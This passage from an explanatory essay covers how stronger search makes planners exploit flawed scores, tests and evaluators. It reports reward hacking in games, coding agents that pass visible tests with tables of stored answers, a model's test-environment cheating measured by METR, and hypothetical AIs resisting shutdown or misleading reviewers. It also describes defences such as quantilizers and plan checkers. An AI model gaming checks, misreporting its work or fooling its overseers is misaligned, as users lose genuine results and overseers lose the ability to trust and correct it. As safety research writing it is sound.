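The estimates for the unfamiliar routes are correct on average, at 12, but the planner does worse the more of them it examines. It could avoid this by discounting the unreliable estimates, but that requires a measure of how unreliable they are.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a policy chosen with a model can appear to have large benefits that do not exist, even if the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated and researchers evaluate the policy on separate data. Leaving out something like the ward causes an error that is even harder to correct, because it always favours the harmful plan and so does not average out over repeated estimates.

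However, errors in the score do not always make a larger search worse. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N candidates, scores them with a proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. They treat the score as the candidate's true quality plus a random error, and the result depends on how often very large errors occur:

| Errors in the score | True quality of the chosen candidate as N grows |
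|---|---|
| Follow a bell curve | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Large errors somewhat more common (Laplace distribution) | Rises, then levels off |
| Very large errors fairly common (heavy tails) | Rises at first, then falls back to that of a random candidate |
| Follow a bell curve, but vary most for the worst candidates | Can fall below that of a random candidate |

When errors have heavy tails, an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a large error than from high quality, so it is almost no evidence of quality. In the last case, the worst candidates produce most of the extreme scores. The first three rows apply only if the size of the error is unrelated to the candidate's quality. This isn't true of a plan like D, which scores well because of what makes it harmful.

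### What a larger budget does

Suppose a planner draws plans at random, and one in 10,000 exploits an omission and outscores every other plan. The planner then chooses such a plan whenever it draws one. By the formula for repeated draws in the previous section, the risk depends on the budget:

| Plans drawn for each decision | Chance of choosing the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
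| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a scoring system is faulty only for the top fraction d of candidates, the fault has little effect on the average quality of the chosen candidate until N is around 1/d. Developers usually evaluate such systems by their average accuracy over all candidates, which a fault in the top 0.01% barely changes. But best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate it samples, so with N = 64, nearly half of its choices come from the top 1% of all candidates.

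Few planners draw plans completely at random. A good heuristic may lead the search to a harmful plan within a few steps, while a bad one may delay finding it for far longer than these figures suggest.

### Exploits in games and simulations

A system is reward hacking when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them, and many of these accounts involve reward hacking. In one, researchers trained a program to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the program still scored 20% more than human players on average.

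In another case, a test based on the game StarCraft II rewarded programs for damaging enemy units. Some units have shields that recharge. The programs learned to let the shields recharge and then damage them again, even though they could have destroyed the units.

In a third case, the flaw is in the model of the world rather than in the objective. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game Doom. In some runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting at all. This trick would fail in the real game, so the model offered the agent an option that didn't exist, whereas the map in the footbridge example left out one that did.

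In these cases the search took place during training, as the programs tried out ways of behaving, but the same logic applies to a planner that searches through plans. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether exploits become more common as that search grows stronger. They trained networks of different sizes for each of nine proxy objectives in four simulated environments, with the largest networks 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and for four of these the drop was abrupt.

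One of the abrupt drops occurred in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. But the average journey took longer because the stopped car was stuck.

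Someone who had watched only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends is not enough to catch every case. Comparing the proxy with the true objective would not have given a reliable warning either, because the two were strongly correlated in most of their cases.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied a more gradual version in language models. A reward model is a network that scores answers, usually trained on human judgements. They used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judges and optimised answers against other, imperfect reward models. Too much optimisation lowered the gold-standard score, whether they trained the language model further or drew more answers and kept the one the imperfect model scored highest. Larger language models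 gave better answers, but the gap between the imperfect score and the gold-standard score was about as large as for smaller ones.

More recent work finds the same rise and fall as the number of samples grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the pattern with several reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But in public data on several kinds of task, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. The data had only 32 candidates per prompt, so by their own argument they could easily have missed a fault in the top 1% of scores.

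### A robot arm with a flawed checker

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how a larger search affects safety. In the study, a simulated robot arm handles objects while avoiding obstacles and people's hands. At each step, a neural network proposes N short sequences of movements. A checker predicts the result of each sequence in a physics simulator and scores it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The arm then carries out the sequence with the highest score.

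The researchers added errors only to the checker. In one version, its object positions were off by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In two others, it underestimated or overestimated how strongly the arm would respond. They ran 60 tasks ten times each.

| Candidates and checker | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, flawed checkers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
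| 75 candidates, perfect checker | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Even with flawed checkers, a larger search made the arm slightly safer on average, but it made the arm less safe on some tasks. In the hardest tasks near people, with a checker that overestimated the arm's response, the number of runs that broke a rule rose from five in 50 (10%) to nine in 50 (18%) as N went from 30 to 75. This increase could be chance, because it is only four runs and Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect.

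Their analysis of individual decisions is more informative. An arm can choose an unsafe movement for two reasons. The checker may predict the harm, but the progress on the task outweighs the penalty. Or the checker may miss the harm and score the movement as safe. To isolate the second kind, the researchers applied a stricter rule to the candidates saved from earlier runs, allowing only movements the checker predicted to be safe. This rule selected an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75.

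Part of that rise may have occurred simply because the larger search made more choices. The rule selects nothing when every candidate looks unsafe, which happens less often with 75 candidates than with five. But the finding also fits the optimiser's curse, since a larger search finds more movements that are safe and more that the checker wrongly rates as safe.

### Coding agents that exploit their tests

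Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, usually work towards passing a set of tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave them 30 large programming tasks. For each task, the agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. A program that met the specification would pass both sets.

In one case, the search found the equivalent of route D. The task was to build a C compiler, and a tree-search program chose which of an agent's attempts to develop further.

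| Attempt in the same search | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine compiler of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| A table of stored answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% |

The search found the real compiler first, but later found the table and selected it because it scored higher. If the budget had run out in between, the user would have received an incomplete but real compiler.

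Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap between the two sets of tests as the search continued. The typical gap never disappeared, and the largest gaps often grew. But deliberate exploits like the table were rare. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together, which is closer to bad engineering than to cheating. The gap therefore overstates how often the agents found a plan like D.

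Other studies differ on whether more capable agents exploit their tests more often. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), agents exploited a visible score in 403 of 1,326 runs, and the more capable agents did so more often. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) also found more exploits from more capable models. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend over time, and among Anthropic's reasoning models the rate of exploits fell as capability rose.

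Greater capability can raise or lower the rate of exploits. It makes an agent more likely to find an exploit, but it also improves the agent's honest solutions, and the agent chooses an exploit only if it scores higher than those. Gabor and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In nine of their 154 problems, faulty tests rejected some correct answers. Three commercial coding agents wrote the expected answers straight into their programs in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the others. Gabor and colleagues also caution that the rate may be falling because the set of problems is fixed. As models learn to solve those problems honestly, exploits may occur on harder ones instead.

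A longer chain of thought is another form of search, and its effect also varies. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examines language models that had learned some reward hacking during training. Step-by-step reasoning strengthened the activations associated with reward hacking in Llama and Falcon models, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen models. These results measure internal activations, so they do not show how often each model hacked its reward.

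Exploits can also make a system's capability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

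| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. They come from the same model and the same tasks, and they differ so much because the model often met the scoring rule without doing the task as intended. METR did not vary the search budget, so the result does not show that more search led to more cheating. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate of cheating.

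### What more search is good for

Larger searches often find better plans that are acceptable. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), leading language models did better on all seven benchmarks when they had more computation for each task. The gains beyond the usual test budgets were large in research mathematics and cybersecurity, and much smaller in software engineering and health. The proxy also worked as intended in a case from Pan and colleagues, who rewarded an agent in the game Riverraid for surviving with as few shots as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and typically earned more points in the game.

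A short search can also cause harm that the objective penalises. Suppose the hospital adds a penalty of 20 for entering the ward, which the robot would do on the second leg of route D. A planner that looks only one leg ahead compares first legs of 3, 4, 6 and 2, so it chooses D and sends the robot towards the ward. A planner that looks two legs ahead calculates a total of 27 for D and chooses B.

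A planner can also spend part of its budget on checking for harm. It might simulate its ten best plans in more detail, or search for anything that could go wrong with the best one. In the robot-arm experiment, a perfect checker cut the share of runs that broke a rule by more than half. But a check can only find harms that it can recognise, and if the planner searches for plans that pass, it will favour the ones that exploit the check's mistakes. Checking also uses up computation. When no exploits occurred, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* found that looking for them left less of the budget for new attempts and led to lower scores. (The next section covers the limits of such remedies.)

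### Never found, or found and rejected

A planner that has never found a harmful plan may behave exactly like one that found and rejected it. Suppose three planners all send the robot along route B, at a cost of 9. The first has a bad estimate for route D, which goes through the ward, and never examines it. The second examines D, but its model adds 5 for entering the ward, which brings D's cost to 12. The third planner's model has no action that can take the robot into the ward.

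| Planner | With a better search | If B is blocked, A costs 15 and C costs 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Never examined D | Takes D | May take D, depending on its estimates |
| Adds 5 for the ward | Takes B | Takes D |
| Cannot enter the ward | Takes B | Takes A |

The second planner does reject the route through the ward, but only while the alternative costs less than 12. Otherwise it accepts the harm in return for a shorter trip, as some of the checkers did with the robot arm. A developer who wanted the ward to be off limits under any circumstances would need the third planner.

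One can distinguish the three by having each planner compute the cost of route D. The first returns 7, the second returns 12, and the third returns an error saying the plan is invalid. This tests the objective and the model without depending on the search. But someone has to think of D first, so the test can't be applied to omissions nobody has thought of, which are the most worrying.

Even when a neural network finds a harmful plan and rejects it, the rejection may depend on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have found and rejected blackmail in the experiment described earlier, but it refrained partly because it had recognised that it was being tested. It might not have that reason in real use.

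A harmful plan can also go unnoticed after the system carries it out. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that more serious tendencies would show up too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Fewer observed exploits could therefore mean that systems reject exploits, fail to find them or hide them better.

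### What tests of a weaker planner can show

If a weaker planner chooses a harmful plan, the test has exposed a fault in the objective or the model. A stronger planner with the same objective and model will probably choose that plan too, unless it finds one that scores higher. The higher-scoring plan could be harmless, as B would be if it cost 6, or it could be a worse exploit.

A test in which the planner chooses no harmful plans is much weaker evidence. Suppose a planner makes 300 decisions, drawing 100 plans for each, and never chooses a harmful one. We assume again that it would choose a harmful plan whenever it drew one. The test covered 30,000 draws, so we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1 in 10,000 plans is harmful. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a planner that draws 10,000 plans for each decision will choose a harmful one 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove a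 similar limit for best-of-N, where no finite set of test candidates can guarantee that quality will keep rising with budgets larger than the set.

Extrapolation sometimes works. Gao and colleagues could predict the gold-standard score because the effect of over-optimisation changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. The abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues found are harder to predict, because the smaller networks showed little sign of the behaviour that appeared in the larger ones. Testing at several budgets, including some larger than the planner will have in use, can reveal some of these changes early, but it cannot rule out a change just beyond the largest budget tested.

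A proof about the model applies to stronger planners without extrapolation. Suppose the second leg of D costs 8 instead of 5, and someone proves that every route through the ward costs at least 10. Any planner guaranteed to find the cheapest route will avoid the ward, because B costs 9. A weaker planner that overlooks B could still choose a route through it.

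## Keeping harmful plans out of the search

The hospital could keep its robot out of the sterile ward in three ways. It could let the planner consider every route and reject those that break a rule. It could still let the planner consider every route, but have it select less strictly by score. Or it could use a planner that never generates the route through the ward. Any of these can deal with route D, because somebody has noticed it. They differ in how they handle harmful plans that nobody has thought of, and a planner that gets better at finding such plans.

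### Rules and plan checkers

A hard constraint is a condition that every plan must meet. If the model has a hard constraint against robots entering the ward, the planner avoids the ward however long the other routes are, which a penalty doesn't guarantee. If every other route is blocked, the planner returns no plan, and a person has to decide what to do.

Engineers can write the ban into the model or have a separate program, a plan checker, examine each finished plan. For a single delivery the result is the same, because the checker rejects D at 7 and the planner then returns B at 9. For twenty deliveries with four routes each, about 100 billion combined plans cost less than the cheapest plan that stays out of the ward, and all of them use D at least once. A planner that sent whole plans to the checker in order of cost would have to go through them all, but with the ban in the model it would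 never build them. A checker is easier to add to a planner that nobody can modify, such as a language model that writes its plans as text.

In both cases the protection depends on how people word the rule. Suppose the staff add rules one at a time, each after somebody notices a bad plan:

| Rules so far | Cheapest route left | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Through the ward by the east door | 7 |
| Robots may not use the east door | Through the ward by the west door | 7.5 |
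| Robots may not enter the ward | Through the room where staff put on sterile clothing | 8 |
| Robots may not enter the ward or that room | Hand the parcel to a visitor, who crosses the ward | 8.5 |
| Nobody may carry a parcel through either | Route B | 9 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. A ban removes the plan with the best score, but whatever made that plan score well often makes similar plans score well too. The planner then moves to the closest plan that the ban doesn't cover.

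*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable it considers giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it considers cocaine, then inventing a drug that isn't on any list, then paying people to administer heroin. After a further penalty it goes back to helping with the rubbish and all seems well, until it thinks of altering people's brains directly. By then it can stop the programmers from editing its goal. While the AI was behaving well, an observer could not tell whether the rules covered every harmful plan or the AI had just not found the next gap.

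According to the article, the problem arises when a system searches for anything that achieves its goal, its world is too complicated for people to list the neighbouring plans, and its designers can't state exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet these conditions. If we ban the centre square, we can check that no other square does the same job. Chess is too large for such a check, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching the definition of a win.

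The evidence from real systems is mostly anecdotal. Arbital points to businesses that respond to a new law with a practice that barely complies with it. A reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cites Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for devising strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when a rule change blocked one of its strategies, Eurisko found a similar one that the new rules allowed.

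One commenter on the Arbital article agrees that "maximise this, but not by these bad methods" looks hopeless, and so doubts that sensible developers would build such a system. Yudkowsky replies that he expects advanced systems to maximise something over a rich set of options, whatever their developers call it. They therefore disagree more about what people will build than about whether patches work.

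*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests giving the AI many example rules and having it infer what they have in common. Ideally, the AI would work out that it should not imprison small children, even if the examples were about something quite different. It might also learn to manipulate the people who supply the examples, and the post leaves open whether anyone can prevent this.

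Arbital recommends approving certain kinds of plan and forbidding everything else. The hospital would list the corridors that the robot may use. If the list leaves out something safe, the robot loses a good plan, such as the route over the footbridge. That is usually a safer mistake than leaving a harmful plan off a list of bans, which lets that plan through. Approved actions can still do harm in combination. For example, the robot might carry infectious waste along one approved corridor and bring clean instruments back along another.

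### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a planner that selects less strictly. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

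Suppose human porters take route A on 50% of their trips, B on 30%, C on 19.9% and D, which is against the rules, on 0.1%. Ranked by distance, the top 10% of trips includes all the trips along D, and trips along B make up the other 9.9%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore takes D 1% of the time and B 99% of the time.

| q | Chance of taking D | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the porters) | 0.1% | 10.1 |
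| 0.1 | 1% | 8.98 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 8.8 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 7 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 saves more than 1 unit per trip. Lowering it again to 0.01 saves less than 0.2 units but makes the trip through the ward ten times as likely.

The quantilizer limits harm without knowing which plans are harmful. Let P(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Plans outside the top fraction get a probability of zero. The probabilities of the others have to add up to 1 instead of q, so each grows by a factor of at most 1/q:

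Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

If harm(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a) × harm(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × harm(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most the base distribution's expected harm divided by q. If the base distribution's expected harm is 0.000001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's is at most 0.0001.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy raises some plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, all the hidden harm may lie in that plan. *When to use quantilization* notes this weakness in a common compromise, a planner that maximises a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to people. Such a planner tends to settle on a single plan, however rarely people choose it, so the possible harm has no limit.

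Best-of-N sampling, which is already in use, has a similar guarantee. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing plans from a trusted language model and either keeping those above an estimated cut-off score or taking the highest-scoring of N draws. Best-of-N can choose a harmful plan only if at least one draw produces it, and the chance of that is at most N times the plan's base probability. So N takes the place of 1/q, and the bound holds even if the scores are badly wrong.

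These limits also restrict what the planner can achieve. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does roughly as well as the best of 100 attempts by the porters. A plan they would produce once in a million attempts stays rare, whether it is disastrous or brilliant.

### Where the guarantee fails

The bound protects against harmful plans only if the base distribution makes them rare. If the porters took D on 5% of their trips, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take it half the time. MIRI gives the example of an AI that reduces deaths from cancer by making another fatal disease more common. A quantilizer is unlikely to adopt this plan if the base distribution gives it a very low probability, but a base distribution that gave every possible plan the same probability would not protect against it.

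The guarantee also assumes that whatever the score leaves out makes plans worse, or at least not much better. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose porters on route C stop to check on patients, and the benefit on average cancels the harm they do on D, so their average record looks harmless. A quantilizer that never takes C loses the benefit but still causes the harm on D. If hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only copying the base distribution exactly has a guarantee. If the possible harm per plan is limited but the hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying or ordinary maximising.

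Carey compared quantilizers with maximisers and imitators on three simulated tasks, each with a faulty score. The maximisers exploited the fault in every task. A car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, a one-legged robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations and, by the true measure, did better than the maximisers on every task.

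Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat the imitator on the one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators on the car and at pinball. The guarantee applied only to pinball. The description of the method gives 0.125 as the lowest q, so it is unclear how Carey obtained the result for 0.01. The learned quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones, so these results are better evidence about whether the method is practical than about whether the theorem is correct.

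The risk grows with repeated use. Over twenty deliveries, porters who take D on 0.1% of trips have about a 2% chance of entering the ward at least once, compared with about 18% for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

When harm takes many steps, quantilizing each step separately multiplies the increase in risk. Suppose the robot reaches a dangerous area only after six unusual turns in a row, and porters make each turn 1% of the time, so they would make all six about once in a trillion trips. If each turn has the highest score at its junction, a planner that quantilizes every turn with q = 0.1 makes each one 10% of the time and all six once in a million trips. With q = 0.01, it makes all six every time. Quantilizing the complete trip with q = 0.01 would raise the probability by a factor of only 100, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans, which becomes harder to estimate as the plans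 get longer.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions in Markov decision processes, models in which the effects of an action depend only on the current state. It gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, but assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the harm from the others. Harm that arises only from a particular sequence of decisions seems to violate that assumption.

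### Satisficing and power

Choosing plans less strictly may not help if most of the acceptable ones are dangerous. Suppose a robot can bring about one outcome if it lets people switch it off and 99 others if it stops them. It scores the outcomes, then picks at random from those above a threshold. For every scoring rule that leads it to accept being switched off, we can swap scores between outcomes to get many more that lead it to resist. In this sense, most goals lead the robot to keep its options open. The argument applies to satisficers of this kind and to quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, as well as to maximisers.

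The argument is based on a count of possible scoring rules. Developers don't choose a rule at random, so the count is not the probability that their system will resist. The argument also assumes a planner competent enough to bring about the outcomes it picks, so it doesn't apply to a robot that moves at random.

Herbert Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable plan it finds. If it starts with plans that people commonly use, it may stop long before it reaches one that involves resisting people. Its safety then comes from the generator that proposes plans, and would be lost if the search order changed. An imitator, or a quantilizer based on human behaviour, is similarly biased towards ordinary plans, but the quantilizer's bound makes this bias explicit.

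### Staying close to a learned policy

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a base model, which had learned only to predict text. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model's distribution from the base model's. If the base model gives an output a probability of p, making that output certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. This is about 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million output, and it is infinite for an output that the base model never produces.

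The base model only imitates the people the developers trust. Suppose the porters never take route D through the ward, but a program trained on their trips still gives that route a probability of 0.1%. A planner that copies the program exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the porters.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the problem persists even with an ideal imitator. Their imitator treats every computer program as a possible description of how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose one program has predicted the porters well. Another makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, such as both lifts failing at once, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The imitator can't tell the two apart from past trips, because the lifts have never failed together.

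The second program is longer, but not by much if the goal and the event are easy to describe. If it needs n more bits, its weight is at least 1/2^n of the first program's. Once the lifts fail, a planner can therefore switch to pursuing reward while diverging from the imitator by about n bits, even if no porter would behave that way. With n = 10, the imitator would assign the switch a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000.

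More data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations but hardly helps here. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers could therefore raise the limit on divergence only extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

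In one experiment, the language model Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent wrote the teacher's. The agent earned a reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, and its total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation was capped. With a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral predicted more silence.

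With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less reliably. That budget is enough for the agent to always do something that Mixtral gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher in such circumstances would repeatedly say nothing to a student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. The agent had probably exploited a mistake in Mixtral's imitation of people.

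When comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original teacher to the one with a 20-nat budget 88.7% of the time, and to the one with a 10-nat budget 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average divergence per token was lower, but empty replies were about as common as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more common at 20. A small average divergence can therefore include one early departure that changes everything after it.

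The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run, and the worst outcome in the experiment was that the teacher was rude. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the experiment did not test whether plans with nearly maximal reward are simple. It does support the narrower claim that a planner can find simple behaviour that an imitator has failed to rule out.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible descriptions of the porters and gives each route the lowest probability that any of them allows:

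| Route | Description 1 | Description 2 | Description 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| D | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 88%, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 12% of the time. The theory makes it very likely that the imitator's list contains the true description, and if it does, the imitator never gives a route a higher probability than the porters do. A planner that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the porters, and if the porters never enter the ward, the planner doesn't either. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently for a real system, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a small collection of neural networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

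### Not searching for the evaluator's mistakes

Some alignment researchers reject searching all plans for the one with the highest evaluation. Suppose a language model writes plans for the hospital and a safety reviewer grades them. If the model's goal is a high grade, a plan that misleads the reviewer serves that goal as well as a safe plan does, and the model can write one without tampering with the reviewer. The optimiser's curse affects any selection by imperfect scores, but here the planner is also looking for the reviewer's errors on purpose.

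The reviewer would have to judge every plan correctly, including the most deceptive text the model could write. A better reviewer might not solve this, because a better planner can look for subtler mistakes in the reviewer's judgment. These researchers would rather have a planner that aims to protect patients than one that aims to have the reviewer rate it as protecting them.

Such a planner would still evaluate plans, but it would also think about how to search for them. It could predict that searching all possible plans for the highest score would turn up one that fooled its own judgement. Since it wants the patients to be safe, it would avoid that search and exclude the parts of the space where it expected to find such plans. Similarly, people planning a trip to the shops think of two or three ways to go, rather than searching for the description of a trip that would impress them most.

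The main objection to keeping harmful plans out of the search is that capable planners have to compare many plans, and choosing the best of the remaining ones is still maximising. People consider few plans and still fall for scams and dangerous ideologies. A planner that did as much thinking as a whole society might often encounter such ideas. Supporters reply that scams usually succeed because someone else designed them to deceive, and that making a mistake is different from looking for one. They accept that people sometimes mislead themselves, so the dispute is partly about how common dangerous ideas are.

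A related worry is that a planner that limits its search will lose to one that doesn't. The reply is that searching everything wastes effort, because the planner has to keep its own search from exploiting errors in its evaluation. That may be true of a search over all plans, but it is less convincing for a modest increase in the number of plans, since the larger searches described earlier often produced better results.

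Another objection is that this moves the problem from the evaluator to the planner. Somebody has to train the planner to care about patients, and the training may teach it a slightly different goal. A planner meant to prevent infections might instead learn to reduce the number reported, which it could do by having doctors test fewer patients. It would then pursue the wrong goal without trying to deceive anyone. Supporters reply that a planner trained to please a reviewer can also learn the wrong goal, and that it has the further problem of trying to fool the reviewer. Critics answer that a reviewer can say it is unsure and ask for more time, whereas a planner with its own goals needs the right ones from the start.

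The experiments described earlier offer only indirect evidence on this dispute. In the robot-arm study by Khattar and colleagues, the arm would not have been safer without the flawed checkers' selection, because the network's own proposals were often unsafe. In the C compiler task, the generator wrote the table of stored answers and the evaluator scored it higher than a real compiler, so fixing either the generator or the evaluator would have helped.

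A generator that seldom proposes harmful plans can also still let them into the search. More simulations, or a few good early results, can lead the search to plans that the generator gave a low probability, as happened with AlphaGo's move 37.

### What each design relies on

As a planner becomes more capable, each design depends on something different to remain safe:

| Design | What has to be right | What greater capability does |
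|---|---|---|
| Banning particular plans | The rules cover every harmful plan that would score best | Finds gaps in the rules |
| Allowing only approved actions | No combination of approved actions is harmful | Finds new combinations |
| Quantilizing | The base distribution rarely contains harmful plans | Leaves the bound unchanged while q and the base distribution stay the same |
| Staying close to a learned policy | The imitator rules out what people would never do | Finds cheap departures in new situations |
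| Caring about the outcome instead of its evaluation | The planner has learned the right goal | Helps avoid mistakes if the goal is right, and increases the harm if it is wrong |

Quantilizers tolerate the worst evaluators, but their design also limits how good their plans can be. People who want better results will tend to lower q, which weakens the guarantee. A planner with the right goal would not need this limit. However, no current test can establish that a planner has learned exactly the right goal, and an error may show only when the planner has new options.

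Developers can combine some of these protections. Suppose a generator produces a harmful plan once in a million draws, a checker misses one in ten of those, and the planner draws 100 plans and chooses the best one that passes. It can choose a harmful plan only if at least one of the 100 is harmful and the checker misses it. The probability of this is at most 100 × 0.000001 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000, however highly the harmful plan scores. But developers have to measure the checker's miss rate on harmful plans from this generator. If they later train the generator to pass the checker, it may learn to write harmful plans that the checker misses, and they can no longer rely on either rate.
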